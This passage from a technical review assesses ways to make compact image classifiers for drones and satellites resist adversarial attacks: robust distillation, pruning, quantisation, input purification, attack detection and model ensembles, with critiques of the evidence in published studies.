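| MobileNetV2, RSLAD | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| MobileNetV2, CGARD | 82.19% | 50.86% |
| Wide ResNet teacher (ST) | 84.75% | 54.33% |

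These tests are much more reliable than those on overhead images, because AutoAttack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. They show that a compact network can gain substantial robustness but loses about ten points of clean accuracy. A good teacher improves both robustness and clean accuracy compared with standard adversarial training, which reduces the trade-off between them.

CGARD, the new method, searches for two altered versions of each training image, one that is hard for the student and one that is at least as easy for the teacher as the clean image. It then trains the student so that its output on the hard version matches the teacher's outputs on both versions. CGARD gained only 0.58 points over RSLAD, a 2021 method that trains the student on the robust teacher's probabilities instead of the labels, and a difference that small could be chance. Most of the benefit comes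 from having a robust teacher at all, and the simpler RSLAD would be a sensible place to start.

Distillation also narrowed the robustness gap between the larger and smaller networks. ResNet-18, which has about five times as many parameters as MobileNetV2, was 2.9 points more robust under AutoAttack with standard adversarial training and 1.6 points more robust with CGARD.

In *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same team used the student's outputs to help refine the teacher after the usual distillation. The refined teacher then trained the student for another 30 passes through the data. For a MobileNetV2 trained with a method called AdaAD, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.57% to 50.36% with one teacher, but only from 49.95% to 50.02% with a larger one. The methods all seem to level off at around 51% for this network.

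A more robust teacher does not necessarily produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) examines several teachers, including leading entries in the public RobustBench ranking, that resist attack well but pass on little of that robustness through existing distillation methods. An operator should therefore try more than one teacher and judge each by the student it produces.

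Scarce labels could make adversarial training and distillation from robust teachers harder on overhead images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while EuroSAT has about 2,700 images per class in total and UC Merced has 100. EuroSAT's 64×64-pixel tiles are also the closest in size to CIFAR-10 images, so it would be the natural dataset for a first test of a robust MobileNetV2 student, using AutoAttack to measure robustness.

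## Compression experiments: making a robust network small

Small networks gain less from adversarial training than large ones, so a designer might instead train a large network to resist attacks and then shrink it. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods for removing weights from a network while keeping it robust. Fifteen remove the weights after training, and nearly all of those then retrain the smaller network adversarially to fine-tune it. This retraining seems to matter. A review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), found conflicting evidence on whether pruning itself helps or harms robustness, but concluded that skipping the retraining makes the network much less robust.

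Only one of the experiments below used overhead images, and those were radar images. Most of the others used CIFAR-10 or ImageNet photographs.

### Pruning under a robustness limit

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, shrank networks that identify vehicles and ships in SAR images. (Their framework is unrelated to the detector defence of the same name by Wang and colleagues.) They designed it for FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure to suit a particular network. It works like this:

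1. Train the full network against ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.
2. For each remaining channel, estimate how much hardware cost its removal would save and how much the network relies on it.
3. Divide the saving by the importance, and remove the channel with the highest score.
4. Attack the smaller network with 20-step PGD on a small set of images. If accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
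5. Fine-tune the saved versions with ten epochs of adversarial training, then convert the weights of the main layers to 8 bits.

A channel with a saving of 4 and an importance of 0.2 scores 20 (4 / 0.2), so the program removes it before one with a saving of 6 and an importance of 0.6, which scores 10 (6 / 0.6). The program saves a copy of the network each time it shrinks by a set factor, so the user can choose among several sizes.

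The user decides what "cost" means, such as processing time, memory blocks or the number of multiply-accumulate operations (each one multiplies a weight by an input and adds the result to a running total). For operations, the saving from removing a channel is

M × K² × H × W,

where M is the number of input channels, K is the filter width, and H and W are the height and width of the layer's output. A channel in an early layer with 32 inputs, 3×3 filters and a 64×64 output saves about 1.18 million operations. One in a late layer with 128 inputs and an 8×8 output saves about 74,000, although it has four times as many weights. The early channel therefore goes first unless it is at least 16 times as important.

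The best measure of importance in their tests was

S = | mean( z · ∂L/∂z ) |,

where z is the channel's output and L is the loss. It estimates how much the loss would change if the channel's output became zero. As Wickramasinghe and colleagues define it, the loss comes from clean images, so S is only a stand-in for importance to robustness. Channels that a robust network relies on for clean images probably matter under attack too, and the test in step 4 limits the damage when they don't.

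The table shows results before and after pruning and conversion to 8 bits, with operations as the cost.

| Network and dataset | Size (MB) | Operations (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, MSTAR | 1.96 → 0.54 | 585 → 123 | 97.57% → 97.48% | 75.71% → 73.77% |
| AlexNet, MSTAR | 228.12 → 12.50 | 236 → 77 | 92.29% → 92.41% | 75.42% → 73.11% |
| Two-Stream, MSTAR | 1.01 → 0.18 | 236 → 62 | 94.76% → 94.06% | 83.79% → 82.47% |
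| Attn-CNN, FUSAR-Ship | 1.96 → 0.66 | 585 → 327 | 54.52% → 52.75% | 42.36% → 40.74% |
| AlexNet, FUSAR-Ship | 228.12 → 17.88 | 236 → 177 | 44.96% → 44.56% | 39.04% → 38.99% |
| Two-Stream, FUSAR-Ship | 1.01 → 0.24 | 236 → 75 | 52.05% → 51.40% | 41.81% → 41.29% |

The headline result, a network 18.3 times smaller with 3.1 times fewer operations, is for AlexNet on MSTAR. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 accounts for a factor of four, and pruning accounts for the other 4.6. AlexNet dates from 2012 and has about 57 million parameters here, so there was a lot to prune. The pruned network still has about 12.5 million parameters, too many to count as compact.

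The other two networks, Attn-CNN and Two-Stream, are better evidence about small hardware because they started with only about 490,000 and 250,000 parameters. On MSTAR, pruning removed 37% and 29% of their weights, and operations fell by factors of 4.8 and 3.8. Accuracy under attack fell by less than two points for both. Even a tiny network can apparently run with far fewer operations without losing much robustness.

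The 5% limit applies only during pruning, so the final network can exceed it. On a smaller FPGA, similar to those approved for use in space, a version of Attn-CNN pruned for speed took 3.33 milliseconds per image instead of 17.38. Its accuracy under attack was 70.76%, 6.5% below the starting value. An operator should therefore repeat the attack on the finished network.

The speed gain also depends on the chip. On the larger FPGA, pruning cut the 8-bit AlexNet's processing time from 0.984 to 0.219 milliseconds, because the framework builds circuits to match the remaining channels. On a graphics processor (GPU), the time fell only from 0.405 to 0.395 milliseconds. A drone that carries a GPU may therefore gain little speed from this kind of pruning.

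The FUSAR-Ship results are much weaker evidence. AlexNet classified only 45% of clean images correctly, in a five-class test with what Wickramasinghe and colleagues call severe class imbalance. A network that gives most images the most common label can score fairly well on such a test, and an attack can hardly lower its score. Rehman and Shafique (2026) report an extreme case in *AERIAL*, where removing 70% of the weights from a network that sorts brain signals into four classes cut its clean accuracy to 25.96%, about chance. Its accuracy under PGD was 24.01%, slightly higher than the unpruned network's 22.83%. Per-class accuracy would show whether something similar happened to AlexNet.

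Wickramasinghe and colleagues used PGD both to decide when to stop pruning and as their only test of robustness. Piras and colleagues consider PGD unreliable on its own, especially at its default settings. Using it to decide when to stop pruning could also have favoured networks on which the attack works badly. Running AutoAttack before and after compression would check this.

### What radar images change

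*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) points out that SAR images have a huge range of brightness and are grainy because echoes from neighbouring points interfere. Wickramasinghe and colleagues argue that the noise and low contrast make radar classifiers more sensitive to attack than optical ones. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) proposes a different reason: SAR images contain so little information about the target that networks rely too heavily on the background.

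MSTAR doesn't seem to be an especially fragile task. Before compression, the three networks kept between 75% and 84% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 50% for similar training on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. One likely reason is that MSTAR is easy. In its standard split, the training and test images show mostly the same vehicles from radar angles only two degrees apart. A pruned network that stays robust on MSTAR may therefore lose more robustness in a new region, where the test images resemble the training images less.

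The attacker also has fewer values to change. A 128×128 radar image with one channel has about a ninth as many as a 224×224 colour image. The square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues implies that an attack on the colour image would have about three times the effect. The same budget can also be larger relative to the pixel values in one kind of image than in the other. If a few very bright echoes set the scale of a radar image, a change of 8/255 could be large compared with the dim ground around the target.

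The pruning procedure does not depend on radar, so a designer could apply it to an optical scene classifier. In MobileNetV2, shortcuts add one layer's output to another's, so the program would have to remove the same channel from both. The designer would need new tests on optical images to measure accuracy.

### Replacing layers after robust training

Pruning leaves the type of layer unchanged. Dbouk and Shanbhag instead converted a trained network's ordinary convolutions into a generalised depthwise-separable form, without further training.

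In an ordinary layer, each input channel has N small filters, one for each output channel. If all N filters were multiples of a single pattern, one depthwise filter followed by a pointwise step could replace them exactly. Trained layers are rarely that simple, so converting them to the usual separable form causes large errors. The generalised form lets each input channel have several depthwise filters. If the layer has G of these in total, it needs

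G × (K² + N) weights.

With one filter per channel, this formula is the same as that of an ordinary separable layer. With K² filters per channel, the new layer can reproduce any ordinary convolutional layer exactly, because a K×K filter contains only K² numbers. With fewer than K², singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the filters that give the smallest error.

The layer with 128 inputs, 128 outputs and 3×3 filters from the start of this report has 147,456 weights as an ordinary convolution. With an average of two depthwise filters per channel, it would have 256 × 137 = 35,072 weights, or 4.2 times fewer. With all nine, it would have 157,824, which is more than the ordinary convolution has. The method therefore saves computation only if a few patterns per channel are enough.

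Dbouk and Shanbhag give more filters to the channels where an error is most likely to change the network's answer. They find these channels by using 1,000 attacked training images to measure how strongly each channel's weights affect the gap between the winning score and the others. This ties the approximation more directly to behaviour under attack than the radar framework's importance score does.

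They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100-step PGD at 8/255 and measured speed on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for robots and drones. The MobileNets in the table are ordinary ones they trained adversarially from scratch.

| Network | Images per second | Size (MB) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 28 | 42.6 | 82.41% | 51.55% |
| ResNet-18, converted | 104 | 29.1 | 81.17% | 50.98% |
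| VGG-16 | 36 | 56.2 | 77.49% | 48.92% |
| VGG-16, converted | 129 | 28.7 | 77.17% | 49.56% |
| MobileNetV1 | 125 | 12.3 | 79.92% | 49.08% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70 | 8.5 | 79.59% | 48.55% |

Conversion made ResNet-18 nearly four times faster and lowered its robust accuracy by only about half a point. The converted network has roughly 7.6 million parameters, which barely qualifies it as compact. It was faster than MobileNetV2 and its robust accuracy was 2.4 points higher, but it takes up more than three times as much storage. It could suit a drone that has spare memory and needs fast predictions, but it would have been too large for CloudScout, whose weights had to fit within 5 MB.

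The gain was smaller on larger images. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, speed rose from 15 to 19 images a second, while clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points and robust accuracy, for perturbations of up to 4/255, fell by 1.7 points. Overhead tiles of 224×224 pixels are closer in size to ImageNet photographs than to CIFAR-10 images, so the fourfold gain may not carry over to them.

A more aggressive conversion is possible with retraining. Dbouk and Shanbhag cut VGG-16 to 16.3 MB, which lowered its accuracy under attack to 37.78%. Ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 47.92%, within about a percentage point of the original network's accuracy.

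The method can't shrink a MobileNet, which already uses depthwise-separable layers. It also doesn't compress fully connected layers, which hold more than nine-tenths of AlexNet's weights. *Learning Robust and Lightweight Model through Separable Structured Transformations* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds fully connected layers from the product of much smaller matrices. Two 32×32 matrices, with 2,048 numbers in total, can replace a 1,024×1,024 matrix with more than a million. The paper reports 90% fewer parameters with a loss of less than 1.5 points of robust accuracy. A scene classifier based on MobileNetV2 would gain little, because its final layer is tiny when there are only a few labels.

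### What rounding does to an attack

Quantisation usually rounds the values that pass between layers (the activations) as well as the weights. Suppose an activation can lie between 0 and 6. With 8 bits it has 256 levels, about 0.024 apart, so a perturbation that moves the activation by 0.1 still moves it by about four levels. With 2 bits it has only four levels, at 0, 2, 4 and 6. The same perturbation then has no effect about 95% of the time. In the other 5% or so, it crosses a rounding boundary and the activation jumps by 2, which is 20 times the original change.

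Coarse rounding therefore removes most tiny changes and magnifies a few. A patch that moves the activation by 3 would change the rounded value at either precision.

By this reasoning, converting a network to 8 bits, the usual setting for small hardware, should have little effect on robustness, and most of the evidence supports this. In the radar experiments on MSTAR, converting the unpruned networks to 8 bits lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.4 to 0.7 points. In Rehman and Shafique's experiments on brain signals, one network scored 22.83% under PGD at full precision and 22.57% at 8 bits. Perturbations made on either version worked almost as well on the other, which is evidence that rounding had not just disrupted the attack.

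Some earlier results differ. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes work in which 8-bit networks on small devices were more robust than full-precision ones to some attacks that only query the network. Rounding may hide the small changes in output that such attacks rely on. Dbouk and Shanbhag, however, cite a study in which ordinary quantisation after training made networks more vulnerable.

Larger gains from quantisation are suspect, because rounding also interferes with the gradient. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found that quantised networks appeared robust because their gradients vanished. They corrected this by rescaling the network's scores before computing the loss. If the correct label's score is 20 higher than its only rival's, the gradient of the loss with respect to that score is about two billionths. Dividing both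 scores by 10 cuts the lead to 2 and raises the gradient to about 0.12, without changing the predicted label. With this correction, their attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports signs of both a real effect and a false one. On ImageNet, 2-bit and 4-bit versions of ResNet-34 kept more accuracy than the full-precision version under weak attacks, including AutoAttack, but lost it faster as the budget grew, as expected from the rounding example. Another test applied 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) to three networks without adversarial training. The full-precision network kept 3.21% accuracy, one quantised after training kept 8.32%, and one trained with the rounding in place kept 52.64%.

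The last figure is hard to believe as a measure of real robustness, because this network was trained without adversarial training and still scored higher than the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained MobileNets on CIFAR-10. Gradient masking is a more likely explanation, and the rescaled attack of Gupta and Ajanthan would be a good test for it.

### Patches on quantised networks

The same researchers had already studied patches in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024). They made each patch on a full-precision network and tried it on quantised versions of the same architecture. The table gives success rates for the LAVAN attack, whose patches covered 3.5% of each CIFAR-10 image and 8% of each ImageNet image.

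| Network and dataset | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.22% | 83.73% | 77.30% | 74.18% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 87.17% | 84.73% | 78.29% | 76.67% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 89.10% | 60.12% | 55.32% | 50.66% |

The patches clearly survived quantisation, though not as well as the 2025 study's summary suggests. The summary reports a success rate of over 70% even at 2 bits, which holds for LAVAN on CIFAR-10, but the study's 2-bit rates on ImageNet were between 50% and 66%.

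Guesmi and colleagues attribute the patches' success to their strong, concentrated signal. When they plotted the output of the first three layers, the patch still stood out as a bright region at 2 bits. This fits the rounding example, but the ImageNet results suggest that rounding is only part of the explanation. Inception-v3 lost 29 points between 32 and 8 bits, where rounding is very fine, but fewer than ten between 8 and 2 bits, where it is coarse.

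Training probably explains much of the first drop, because these networks learned with the rounding in place and their weights may have moved well away from those of the full-precision network. The gradients are consistent with this explanation. At 8 bits, the cosine similarity between the patch gradients of the two versions was only 0.28 (1 means the same direction). For Rehman and Shafique's 8-bit networks, which started from the full-precision weights, the similarity between ordinary input gradients was above 0.99. If this is right, part of the apparent protection is just the usual loss when a patch made on one network is used on another. An attacker with the quantised weights could make a patch on them directly.

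Guesmi and colleagues also found that rotating the patch by 30 degrees lowered its success rate on a 2-bit ResNet-56 only from 73.08% to 70.39%. They did not test every angle, although a patch on the ground would have to work at all of them.

8-bit weights therefore do not protect a drone or satellite classifier against adversarial patches. The 2025 study proposes training on patches while switching between bit widths, and reports attack success rates up to 25% lower than with earlier defences.

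### Shrinking a large network or training a small one

All these methods are based on the assumption that a shrunken robust network is better than an equally small one trained robustly from scratch. The radar study did not test this. Ye, Xu and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019). Their method prunes the network during adversarial training by pulling its weights towards a version in which the weakest filters are zero.

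The MNIST experiment used the same tiny network that had collapsed in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Trained from scratch against PGD, it collapsed again, scoring 11.35% on both clean and attacked images. A network with four times as many filters, pruned down to exactly this size, scored 96.22% on clean images and 89.41% under attack.

The tiny network therefore had enough capacity to resist the attack, and it originally collapsed because training from random weights almost never found a solution. Ye, Xu and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing the starting weights, with ten runs of each, and few runs avoided the collapse.

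The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. The table compares narrow versions of ResNet-18 trained from scratch with versions pruned from the full width. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The parameter counts are estimates that assume "size" means the number of filters in each layer, as it does for the other networks in the study.

| Width relative to ResNet-18 | Parameters (millions, estimated) | Trained from scratch | Pruned from full width |
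|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.04 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.17% / 37.99% |
| 1/8 | 0.17 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 71.80% / 42.86% |
| 1/4 | 0.7 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
| 1/2 | 2.8 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |

Pruning gave higher robust accuracy than training from scratch at all four widths, but at two of them the difference was less than a percentage point and could be chance. The gain was clearest for the narrowest network, which is about the size of TakuNetV2. At half width, close to the size of a MobileNet, pruning mostly improved clean accuracy. That improvement may be partly due to chance, because the half-width network trained from scratch did no better on clean images than the quarter-width one, which suggests an unlucky run.

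These gains came from removing whole filters, the kind of pruning that ordinary hardware can exploit. Ye, Xu and colleagues found that removing individual weights preserved more accuracy and robustness, but this saves storage and not necessarily time. Dbouk and Shanbhag measured a Wide ResNet with 95% of its weights removed this way. It had shrunk from 22.3 to 1.1 MB and lost only three points of robust accuracy, but it still processed 17 images a second.

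The networks trained from scratch also had no robust teacher. Distillation raised a MobileNetV2's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by almost six points over standard adversarial training, more than pruning gained at any width in the table. The attacks and networks differ, so this does not prove that distillation is better, but it is now the baseline that pruning needs to outperform.

No published study appears to have compared pruned, distilled and ordinary adversarially trained networks of equal size on overhead images. A first comparison on MSTAR would take little compute, because the pruned Two-Stream network has only about 180,000 parameters and the training set has 2,747 images. Researchers could retrain the same small design from random weights many times, with and without a teacher, to see how much of the pruned network's 82% accuracy under attack depends on its having started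 out larger.

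## Tests of input cleaning, attack detection and model ensembles

An operator who can't retrain a classifier can still add defences around it. Purification cleans each image before it reaches the classifier, detection rejects images that look altered, and an ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. These defences don't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier itself remains as vulnerable as before. They work only if the added step stops the attack.

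### Attacks that take the defence into account

The easiest way to test a purifier is to compute a perturbation on the classifier f alone, then pass the altered image through the purifier g. This assumes an attacker who doesn't know that g exists. An adaptive attack instead looks for the perturbation that does the most harm after cleaning:

max_δ L( f(g(x + δ)), y ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Suppose a blur reduces fine patterns to a fifth of their amplitude but coarse patterns only to nine-tenths. A fine perturbation of 8 levels falls to 1.6, so the defence looks excellent against this perturbation. An attacker who knows about the blur will use a coarse pattern, which falls only from 8 levels to 7.2.

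If the purifier is a neural network, PGD can compute the gradient through both the purifier and the classifier. Some purifiers cause gradient masking, so attacking them takes extra work. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker runs the real rounding step but ignores it when computing the gradient. Random noise changes the gradient on every run, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

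Early purifiers often failed against adaptive attacks. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024) notes that these attacks can defeat purifiers based on autoencoders, which compress and rebuild the image, and on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images.

### Blurring, compression and rounding

Ordinary image filters are the purifiers that need the least computation. Mukta and colleagues tested six of them on two compact networks and a ResNet-50. They used Tiny ImageNet photographs, not overhead images, and a non-adaptive FGSM attack. The table shows each network's accuracy on attacked images with the most successful filter, at the smallest perturbation budget.

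| Network | Best filter | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Rounding to 4 bits | 52.23% |
| MobileNetV2 | Blur, then JPEG compression | 25.99% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | JPEG compression | 0.60% |

With larger budgets, MobileNetV2 stayed below 9% whatever the filter. Mukta and colleagues conclude that filtering fails on depthwise-separable networks because of their architecture.

The EfficientNet-B0 result is poor evidence for this. The smallest budget is about an eighth of a level on the 0–255 scale, while rounding to 4 bits leaves levels 17 apart. Nearly every pixel value in an attacked image should therefore round to the same level as in the clean image. EfficientNet-B0 labelled 57.0% of clean images correctly after this rounding and should have done about as well on the attacked ones, but it scored 0.2%. Either the attacked images differed from the clean ones by far more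 than the stated budget, or something else was wrong with the test. The image-quality measurements for this network already suggested a fault.

The gap between MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 may be real, but these networks differ in much more than their convolutions.

### A denoiser trained to help the classifier

A trained purifier can learn what adversarial perturbations look like. Xu, Yu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, trained a denoising network T on pairs of images, one clean (x) and one altered by repeated FGSM steps (x*). It minimises

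L = L_app + 0.001 · L_per + L_cls.

The first term is the average pixel difference between T(x*) and x. The second compares the features that a fixed ResNet-18 computes from the two images, and the third compares the ResNet-18's output probabilities. The last two are there because an image can look clean and still contain enough of the perturbation to fool a classifier.

Sixteen classifiers were tested on the UAE-RS images made with Mixcut-Attack. The only modern compact convolutional network among them was RegNetX-400MF, which has about 5.5 million parameters in its standard version.

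| RegNetX-400MF on attacked images | UC Merced | AID |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 27.33% | 23.20% |
| JPEG compression | 32.29% | 27.26% |
| Halving the resolution | 40.29% | 28.92% |
| HINet, an ordinary denoiser | 56.67% | 51.28% |
| Task-guided denoiser | 66.38% | 64.78% |

The last two rows are a good controlled comparison because the task-guided denoiser has the same layers as HINet but a different training loss. Training it to help the classifier added 10 to 13 points.

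On UC Merced, the denoiser raised ResNet-18's accuracy only from 2.95% to 9.90%, although it had been trained with a ResNet-18 as its guide. Every other network scored at least 59% after cleaning. ResNet-18's very low accuracy before cleaning suggests that the attack images were made on that architecture, in which case the other 15 networks faced only a transfer attack. An attacker with a close copy of the classifier could do much more damage. Xu and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack, and they do not report accuracy on unattacked images passed through the denoiser.

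### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images a little at a time. As a purifier, it first adds noise to the suspect image x*, which drowns the perturbation, and then removes the noise step by step. After t steps of adding noise, the image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x* + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n,

where n is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. The network then runs t times to work back to a clean image.

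The choice of t is a compromise. With the usual settings, ten steps add noise of about 6 levels out of 255, too little to mask a perturbation of 8 levels. A hundred steps add about 41 levels, which masks the perturbation but may also erase a car that covers only a few pixels.

Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, tested 12 settings for the number of diffusion steps, from 10 to 120, on samples of 100 attacked images. They kept the setting whose output images produced classifier features closest to those of clean images. A satellite receives mostly clean images and has no such sample of attacked ones, so its operator would have to choose the setting in advance.

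The table shows RegNetX-400MF's accuracy on AID. Without an attack or a purifier, it was 94.32%.

| Attack | No purifier | Purifier trained on AID | Purifier trained on UC Merced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.24% | 76.88% | 64.40% |
| Repeated FGSM | 0.02% | 67.72% | 50.68% |
| C&W | 0.00% | 68.20% | 50.02% |
| Mixcut | 23.66% | 59.42% | 51.40% |

The gains are large, but none of these attacks was adaptive. A purifier trained on one dataset also lost 8 to 18 points on another (last column), which matters for a satellite that passes over unfamiliar terrain. A likely reason, given in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), is that diffusion models tend to produce images like those they trained on. The paper warns that this can harm the classifier in ways that clean accuracy alone does not reveal.

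Yu and colleagues report that diffusion easily beat the task-guided denoiser on AID. RegNetX-400MF scored only 30% to 36% with that denoiser, depending on the attack. But in 2022 the same three researchers reported 64.78% for this combination under Mixcut, which would put the denoiser ahead of diffusion, at 59.42%. The undefended accuracies in the two papers are nearly equal, so the attack images were probably about as hard. The denoiser may have been trained differently the second time.

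In *LightPure*, Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) did test a diffusion-based purifier for small hardware against an adaptive attack. The purifier adds noise in a single step and uses a trained GAN to remove it in one pass. They attacked the purifier and classifier together, using a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients to account for the randomness. They computed those gradients in full because a memory-saving approximation in earlier work had made purifiers look more robust than they were.

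Khalili and colleagues tested a purifier on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, but not on overhead images. Accuracy on the two datasets averaged more than 80% when the attacker had to use a substitute classifier. It was lower when the attacker had full access to both the purifier and the classifier, especially on CIFAR-10. The purifier also reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about 4 percentage points.

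### Cleaning features as well as pixels

Cleaning the pixels can leave a faint perturbation that grows as it passes through the classifier's layers. *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) therefore adds a second cleaning stage inside the network.

Its first stage is a diffusion model that treats fine and coarse patterns differently. This fits the finding in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) that perturbations damage fine detail the most. The second stage measures how far an image's early features have drifted from their normal range, then randomly switches off channels, choosing the most vulnerable ones more often when the drift is large.

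The method reportedly improved robustness on UC Merced and AID across several classifiers and attacks, with a good balance between robustness and clean accuracy. The paper's abstract gives no accuracies and mentions no adaptive attack, so it is hard to say how much the second stage helps. Filtering out fine detail is also riskier in overhead images than in ordinary photographs, because objects seen from above can be small enough to be filtered out too.

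*Improving adversarial robustness in remote sensing scene classification via non-local feature decoupling* (2026) works only on the features. It separates features that an attack barely changes from those it changes a lot, then recovers useful information from the second group. Its abstract reports good results on three overhead datasets against both seen and unseen attacks, but again mentions no adaptive attack.

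### Detecting an attack instead of undoing it

Mukta and colleagues propose using the failure of their filters to detect attacks. The classifier would label each image before and after filtering, and raise an alarm if its output probabilities changed by more than a threshold. They argue that this should work well on EfficientNet-B0, because filtering changed the model's answers on clean images but rarely corrected them on attacked ones.

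That argument undermines the detection rule, because if filtering disturbs clean images more than attacked ones, an alarm triggered by large changes will mostly flag clean images. Flagging images whose labels stay the same would not work either. EfficientNet-B0 kept the correct label for 55.2% of clean images after the strongest median filter, so this reversed rule would reject more than half of all clean images. The data also don't show how much the outputs changed on attacked images, since a switch from one wrong label to another counts the same as no change. Mukta and colleagues set no threshold and measured no detection rate, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could evade the rule.

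Lu, Sun and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement of UAV-Oriented Automatic Image Recognition*, tested attack detection on overhead images. Their detector takes features from several layers of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), uses three measures to score how unusual they are compared with those of the training images, and combines the scores into one probability.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

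| Dataset | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 94.2% | 94.1% | 82.3% | 85.2% |
| AID | 95.9% | 95.1% | 81.1% | 84.2% |
| MSTAR (radar) | 86.9% | 87.0% | 77.4% | 78.6% |

DeepFool, like C&W, searches for the smallest image change that alters the predicted label, which leaves less for a detector to find. None of the attacks was designed to avoid detection.

Zaveri and Maiya (June 2026), in *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, found the same weakness in a much broader test. They trained 20 architectures to tell authentic satellite images from three kinds of manipulation: AI-generated content, adversarial patches and small pixel changes. The architectures included conventional networks, models pretrained on Earth-observation data and vision-language models. The models most often confused authentic images with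 those that had subtle pixel changes. They recognised patches and generated content more easily.

IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, likewise found in preliminary work that patches that could fool an overhead object detector were easy to detect. Attack detection may therefore be most useful against printed patches, which purifiers for faint perturbations are not designed to remove. However, Zaveri and Maiya also found that performance fell on images from outside the training data and on unseen variants of a manipulation, which a real attacker could use. They did not design a defence or test adaptive evasion.

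When attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered tiles and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If it checks 100,000 tiles, of which 100 are altered, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Discarding every flagged tile would lose about 5% of the good images, whereas the PhiSat-1 mission allowed its cloud detector only 1.2% false alarms.

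Lu and colleagues consider an attacker who breaks into the Wi-Fi link between a drone's camera and its controller. Drones often send video without encryption, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026). A much simpler check would work against this attacker. If the camera attached a cryptographic authentication code to each image, the receiver could detect a change to even one pixel value. It makes little sense to install a purifier against tampering in transit while leaving the link unsecured. The code would not, however, stop a painted patch, or malware that alters the image before the camera computes the code.

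### Combining networks that fail differently

An ensemble is useful if an attack on one member does not fool the others. In the 2023 benchmark by Mei and colleagues, perturbations transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers. Lu and colleagues found the same on UC Merced and MSTAR, using PGD perturbations computed on a ResNet-18 or a ViT.

A plausible reason is that convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels while transformers compare patches across the whole image, so a perturbation that exploits one kind of processing may have little effect on the other.

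The ensemble averages the output probabilities of three ResNets and three ViTs, with equal weights. Suppose an attack makes each ResNet assign a probability of 0.80 to the wrong label and 0.10 to the right one, while each ViT assigns 0.10 to the wrong label and 0.85 to the right one. The averages are 0.45 for the wrong label and 0.475 for the right one, so the ensemble is correct by a margin of 0.025. An attack that also slightly lowered the ViTs' confidence in the right label would succeed.

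Lu and colleagues tested a model ensemble against six attacks on four datasets, two optical and two radar. With perturbations computed on ResNet-18, the ensemble's error rate was below 30% in 15 of the 24 attack-dataset combinations, and as low as 9.52% for FGSM on UC Merced. With perturbations computed on a ViT, it was below 30% in 14 combinations. Overall, the ensemble performed about as well as adversarial training, without retraining any network.

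This comparison favours the ensemble because the attacker targeted only one of its six members. The other five faced only a transfer attack, whereas an adaptive attack would target the average of all six. The benefit may also come mostly from using networks other than the one attacked. If perturbations made on ResNet-18 rarely fool a ViT, a ViT alone might resist them nearly as well as the ensemble, with a fraction of the compute. The ensemble's advantage is that its designer doesn't need to know in advance which member the attacker will choose.

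Lu and colleagues propose saving power by running the ensemble only after the drone's controller notices obviously manipulated outputs. This could work if a drone over a forest suddenly reports a harbour, but not if an attack swaps one plausible label for another, such as medium-density for dense housing.

### What these defences cost on a drone or satellite

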